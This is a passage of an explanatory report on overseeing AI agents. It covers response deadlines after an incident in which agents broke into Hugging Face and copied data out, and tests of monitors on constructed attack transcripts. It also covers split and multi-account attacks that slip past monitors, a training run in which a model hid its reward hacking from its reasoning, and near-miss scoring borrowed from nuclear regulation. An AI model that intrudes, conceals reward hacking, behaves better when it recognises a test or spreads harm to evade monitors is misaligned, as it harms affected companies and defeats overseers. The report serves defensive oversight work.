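| July 10 | Looking for openings | 1,135 | 24 |
| July 11 | Breaking into Hugging Face and spreading | 7,677 | 160 |
| July 12 | Exploring the internal network and source code | 3,892 | 81 |
| July 13 (until 14:14) | Copying data out and cleaning up | 1,130 | 40 |

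If the alert takes 30 minutes and staff use their full 30 minutes to investigate, the agents have an hour, which is enough time for about 320 actions at the July 11 rate.

These figures are rough. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, most of the actions failed, so a count of 82 actions overstates the agents' progress. But the records cover only what Hugging Face could recover, and leave out much of what the agents did inside OpenAI's network.

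The number of actions also matters less than which ones they are. At 04:35 on July 11, an agent uploaded the file that it used to attack Hugging Face. By 05:04, 29 minutes later, working credentials for Hugging Face's production systems were on the message board. Even if the upload had triggered an immediate page, staff using their full half-hour would have paused the agents one minute too late. An alarm the previous day, when the agents were still looking for openings, would have left enough time.

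The 30-minute rule therefore works best with early alarms. For alarms close to the harm, a company needs a faster response, such as holding the action until a reviewer has checked it or pausing the agents before investigating. OpenAI says its eventual goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

### The cost of stopping honest work

Let p be the chance that an alarm is correct, L the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and W the loss from pausing honest work. Pausing is worthwhile on average when:

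```
p × L > (1 − p) × W,   or   p > W ÷ (L + W)
```

If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, staff should pause whenever the chance that the alarm is correct exceeds about 0.1%. OpenAI's demand for conclusive proof that an alarm is false is reasonable when the stakes are that lopsided, but it would be a poor rule for an agent whose worst likely mistake is a badly formatted sales report.

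There may be too many pauses even when each one is justified. If one run in 10,000 were harmful, alarms from the GPT-4.1-mini monitor in *StepShield* would pass the 0.1% test. But staff would pause nearly 600 honest runs for each harmful one, and would soon start looking for reasons to call alarms false.

The earlier OpenAI system that Tarre described sent people about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or nearly seven a day. If each had started a 30-minute deadline, staff would have spent more than three hours a day on them, with several teams involved each time. Restricting the rule to severe alerts keeps the workload manageable, but a future incident like the one on June 27 could be rated too low to trigger it.

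How disruptive a pause is depends heavily on the work. Many of the ExploitGym agents ran for several days, and a half-hour pause would add only 0.7% to a three-day run. Pausing such agents before investigating would delay them very little, as long as they can resume where they left off. If a pause destroys their progress, a false alarm could waste days of computing.

Responding late also disrupted OpenAI's training work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The intrusion was only part of the reason, since OpenAI was also preparing for Astra, a model it thought might have critical hacking abilities. Still, a pause on June 27 would have interrupted one evaluation that staff already knew was going wrong.

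## Testing the arrangement and noticing when it stops working

A company whose agents rarely do serious harm gets little feedback on its choice of steps to watch. A year without a known incident could mean that the monitors work, that nobody attacked, or that an attack went unnoticed. The company therefore has to produce its own evidence, mostly by testing its monitors on simulated attacks and studying near misses.

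### Running invented attacks past the monitors

Most tests use constructed transcripts, which are records of runs written or altered to contain harmful actions. The company gives them to its monitors and counts how many the monitors flag. An overall count doesn't show which steps matter, so the tester should write several transcripts for each route on the map and note the step at which each one first sets off an alarm.

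Repeating the test with monitoring switched off at one step at a time also shows how much the company relies on each step. If the sales company ignores the credential store and still stops as many attacks in time, its reviews there only duplicate later ones and could go elsewhere. If it stops half as many, it depends heavily on that step and needs a second defence against agents that get the records another way.

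Testing every route takes many transcripts. If the monitors flag all 20 transcripts for a route, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, a company needs 59 transcripts per route without a miss, or 472 for the eight routes on the sales report map. A company that can't produce that many could start with the steps that several routes share.

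The people who drew the map shouldn't write all the transcripts, because they will tend to test only the routes they have already thought of.

### Why good test results may not carry over

In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), the research organisation GovAI studied how AI companies test offline monitors of their internal agents. These monitors read actions after the agent has carried them out, and people then examine the flagged runs and decide how to respond. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies GovAI knows of that have published anything about such monitoring. Both test it with constructed transcripts, which GovAI calls synthetic attacks.

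GovAI concludes that outsiders can't tell from the published results how well the monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person reads it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flagged. This is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases, because the monitor could be missing the same subtle cases that they miss.

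Losses between stages add up quickly. If monitors flag 90% of synthetic attacks, the filters keep 70% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what reaches them, the company acts on only about 50%. If the monitors read only 90% of the agents' work in the first place, the figure drops to 45%. These percentages are invented, but GovAI's recommendations would let outsiders do the same sum with real ones. It asks companies to:

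- report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- report the share of those that reviewers escalate
- report the time between an attack and its detection
- make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real misaligned model might make.

The last is probably the hardest, because companies have few real cases to copy. Pramod and colleagues expect results on their own benchmark to overstate real safety, since no list of forbidden aims is complete and real attackers can be more inventive than the people who write tests. One model, Gemma 4, also wrote the agent's part in all their transcripts and simulated every tool result, so those transcripts may be easier or harder to monitor than a real agent's work.

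A company can narrow the gap by starting from its own runs and changing as little as possible. For example, it could take last quarter's sales report run and change only the recipient of one message. It should also add the test transcripts to the reviewers' ordinary queue without telling them, because people who know they are looking for a planted attack are likely to be more alert than people who have already reviewed dozens of routine alarms.

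### Harm split across messages, runs and accounts

Tests on single transcripts can't show whether a company would notice harm that is visible only across several. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real example. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a news article about the report, the attackers targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the work. The attackers, who Anthropic believes were sponsored by the Chinese state, split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic uncovered it by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

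The easiest version to detect has all the pieces in the same conversation. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues built a set of such tasks for *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). Each breaks a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests that seem innocent. Pramod and colleagues turned 582 of these, along with harmless counterparts, into full agent runs, and mixed unrelated harmless requests into some of them.

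They then measured whether each monitor's first alarm fell inside a "harm window", which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until the tool call that completes the goal. The table shows results for monitors that run on Gemma 4 and flag at most 10% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful runs flagged | First alarm inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, seen alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
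| The purpose of all the tasks together, with the whole record | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's current action, with the whole record | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another model has picked out of the record | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Monitors clearly catch split tasks better when they read the accumulated record. They score poorly on timing almost entirely because they raise alarms before the window starts, and whether those alarms are mistakes depends on the overseer's aims. In one example, the agent drafts an email designed to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails out the stolen data at message 68. The window starts at message 25, so an alarm at message 14 gets no credit, though someone who favours early oversight would call it a success. When the researchers allowed alarms up to four messages early, the share of well-timed alarms rose by 14 to 27 percentage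 points.

But some early alarms respond to the wrong thing. In another test, the agent received the same harmful requests but refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful. Monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these runs with most of the models tested. The timing scores in the table are also too high, because the researchers picked the best alarm threshold after seeing the results. Setting the threshold on separate runs lowered the scores by about 12 points on average.

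A longer record may not be enough when an agent spreads its work over several runs. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden task across several proposed code changes. A monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught the task, but monitors that only read more history did not.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for pieces of a cyberattack that arrive through different user accounts. It works in four stages:

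1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a group with similar conversations from other accounts.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious entries.
4. If a request looks suspicious enough, or the highest scores in its group add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

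The system compares each new conversation only with a summary of each group, so about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than before. The researchers hid attack campaigns in simulated traffic with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
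| 10 | Pooled | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Pooled | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100, more sensitive setting | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100, more sensitive setting | Pooled | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Pooling helps at every setting, but false alarms remain a problem. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a 4.30% false alarm rate means refusing about 1,170 honest users. A campaign counts as caught once the monitor refuses a single request, even if the attacker's other accounts continue. Detection came about 30% sooner than with an ordinary monitor, but on the paper's measure the attacker still took 25 harmful steps first.

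A company that monitors its own agents has an easier job, since it controls all the accounts and knows what it wants to protect. To catch the slow leak of customer records, it could keep separate totals across runs for each recipient, each credential and each outside file the agents have read. Its constructed tests should include sets of runs that are harmful only in combination.

### When training removes the warning sign

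Monitoring can also stop working because the agent changes. If developers penalise an agent whenever it shows a warning sign, it may learn to stop showing the sign while continuing the behaviour that the sign indicated.

Google published a measured example in October 2026. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

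| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who counted only the mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning would have concluded that it had largely stopped hacking, when it was probably hacking more. If the number of hacks rose in line with the 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

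This was one small run on a model Google did not release, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

The same thing could happen to any precursor step. If the sales company trained its agent with a penalty for every alarm at the credential store, the agent might learn to leave credentials alone, or to read them with a tool that the monitor doesn't cover. Choosing the version of an agent that raises the fewest alarms carries a similar risk, because the monitor may be missing that version's misbehaviour.

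Early signs are more vulnerable to this than late ones because many of them aren't necessary for the harm. An agent that leaks records has to send them somewhere, but it doesn't have to write about its plan. A company should therefore keep at least one monitor's results out of training and compare them with the alarms it does train on. Google could detect the problem only because it measured the solutions separately from the reasoning.

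Newer models may also be harder to monitor for other reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Whenever a company changes its agent's model, it should make new test transcripts, since the old ones show only how the previous model worked and wrote.

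### How the nuclear industry scores near misses

Constructed transcripts test for dangers that somebody has imagined. Near misses can reveal others, but a company needs a way to decide which near misses matter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a programme for this since the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

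The programme estimates how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core. NRC (1999) explains that analysts take the failures that happened and map them onto the accident sequences in a risk model of the plant. The model then gives the probability that further failures would have led to core damage. As NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes, there are two kinds of score:

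- **If something disturbs the plant,** such as a loss of outside power, the score is the probability of core damage given that event.
- **If equipment is faulty but nothing else happens,** the score is the increase in the probability of core damage over the time the fault lasted.

An event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million), as an "important" precursor at 10⁻⁴ or above, and as a "significant" one at 10⁻³ or above. The NRC sets a higher minimum for disturbances at plants where a particular standard loss of cooling would score above 10⁻⁶, which keeps routine shutdowns off the list.

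On August 10, 2020, a windstorm cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa, and both emergency diesel generators started automatically. *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (Hunter, 2021) put the chance of core damage at 8 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 1,250, just short of "significant". Yet the emergency systems kept working and inspectors found no violations, according to NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*. The estimate was high because the plant had lost one of its main protections and depended on the others.

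A fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 looked worse. A main transformer failed, the reactor shut down automatically, and the fire brigade took 41 minutes to put the fire out. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, gives it a score of 6 × 10⁻⁶, less than a hundredth of Duane Arnold's. That was below the minimum of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ for a precursor at Waterford, so the fire didn't count as one.

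The scores also show that counting near misses can be misleading. The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. Scoring every event in detail would take a lot of work, so analysts first screen the reports that plants must file. In 2024 they screened out 141 of 165 reports and analysed the other 24.

### Scoring an agent's near misses

An agent's near miss could get a similar score, which is the chance that the agent would have continued towards the harm multiplied by the chance that every remaining safeguard would have failed. Suppose that in the sales example, a monitor at the credential store misses 60% of attacks and a check on outgoing mail misses 10%. These figures and the others below are invented.

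| Event | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads planted text and ignores it | 5% chance of obeying × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.003 |
| The mail check is down for two days and nothing happens | 2 days × 1% daily chance of an attack that gets this far × 0.9 | 0.018 |
| The agent opens the customer database for the attacker, then the run crashes | 80% chance of going on to send the records × 0.1 | 0.08 |
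| The agent tries to send the records and the mail check blocks it | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the table, 0.9 is the share of attacks that the working check would have stopped. The blocked message gets the highest score, although a company might record it as a success, because the check would have failed one time in ten and nothing else stood in the way. The quiet two-day outage is six times as serious as the attempted attack in the first row.

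Scores of this kind would have helped responders at OpenAI on June 27, when they had to decide how much a network scan mattered. That depended on which safeguards still separated the agents from other companies' systems, and so partly on the package server's connection to the internet.

To use such scores, a company would need a map, like a plant's risk model, of the routes to a clearly defined harm. It would also need a miss rate for each safeguard, which it can estimate with constructed transcripts. Multiplying those rates assumes that safeguards fail independently. If the mail check missed half of the attacks that got past the credential monitor, instead of a tenth, the score in the first row would be 0.015, five times as high.

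The chance that the agent would have continued is easier to measure than comparable chances at a reactor, because testers can restart the agent many times from the recorded step, in a sandbox with false data, and count how often it goes on to do harm. If 16 of 20 restarts end with an attempt to send the records, 80% is a reasonable estimate, though an agent that recognises the test may behave better than it would have in the real run.

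Staff would also have to report events that caused no harm, including monitor outages. US law requires nuclear plants to do this, but an AI team may see little point in writing up an attack that its software blocked. Staff would also need to update the estimates often, since a new model can change the agent's behaviour and the monitors' miss rates.

The NRC's thresholds wouldn't suit AI agents. Nobody can estimate an agent's chance of causing harm to within one in a million, and a leaked customer list is much less serious than a damaged reactor core. A company could investigate every event that scores above, say, 0.01 and add up the scores each month. A few high-scoring events could then raise the total even while the number of near misses was falling.

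### Signs to track

For each incident or near miss, the company should record the step at which someone first noticed the problem and the step at which someone acted, because staff may notice a problem weeks before they respond to it. It should also search the log for the earliest step at which a reviewer could have recognised the problem. The early monitors may have stopped working if incidents used to come to light when agents used a credential and now come to light when they send the data, or if the gap between when a problem could have been recognised and when someone noticed it is growing.

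Each watched step needs its own precision figure. If 1 in 20 alarms at the credential store used to be correct and now only 1 in 200 is, the monitor may have got worse, or attacks of that kind may have become rarer. Rerunning the constructed transcripts can help distinguish these explanations. A rise in precision doesn't always mean the monitor has improved, since a monitor that catches only blatant cases will have few false alarms.

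Averages are a poor way to track the time from alarm to action. If nine responses take 10 minutes each and the tenth takes five and a half hours, as OpenAI's did on July 19, the average is about 42 minutes, which is not close to any of the actual times. The company should instead track the slowest responses and the share that came before the last preventable step, with separate figures for nights and weekends.

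Random reviews give the only direct estimate of the harm that the watched steps miss. Suppose the company's agents complete a million runs in 100 days, monitoring at the watched steps catches 400 harmful ones, and reviewers also read 3,000 runs chosen at random. If the reviewers find one harmful run that the monitoring missed, that suggests about 333 such runs in the full million, so the arrangement catches roughly 55% of harmful runs. But one case is very weak evidence, and the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 98%. The company will learn more by tracing how that run got past the monitors, adding its route to the map and searching past logs for others that took it.
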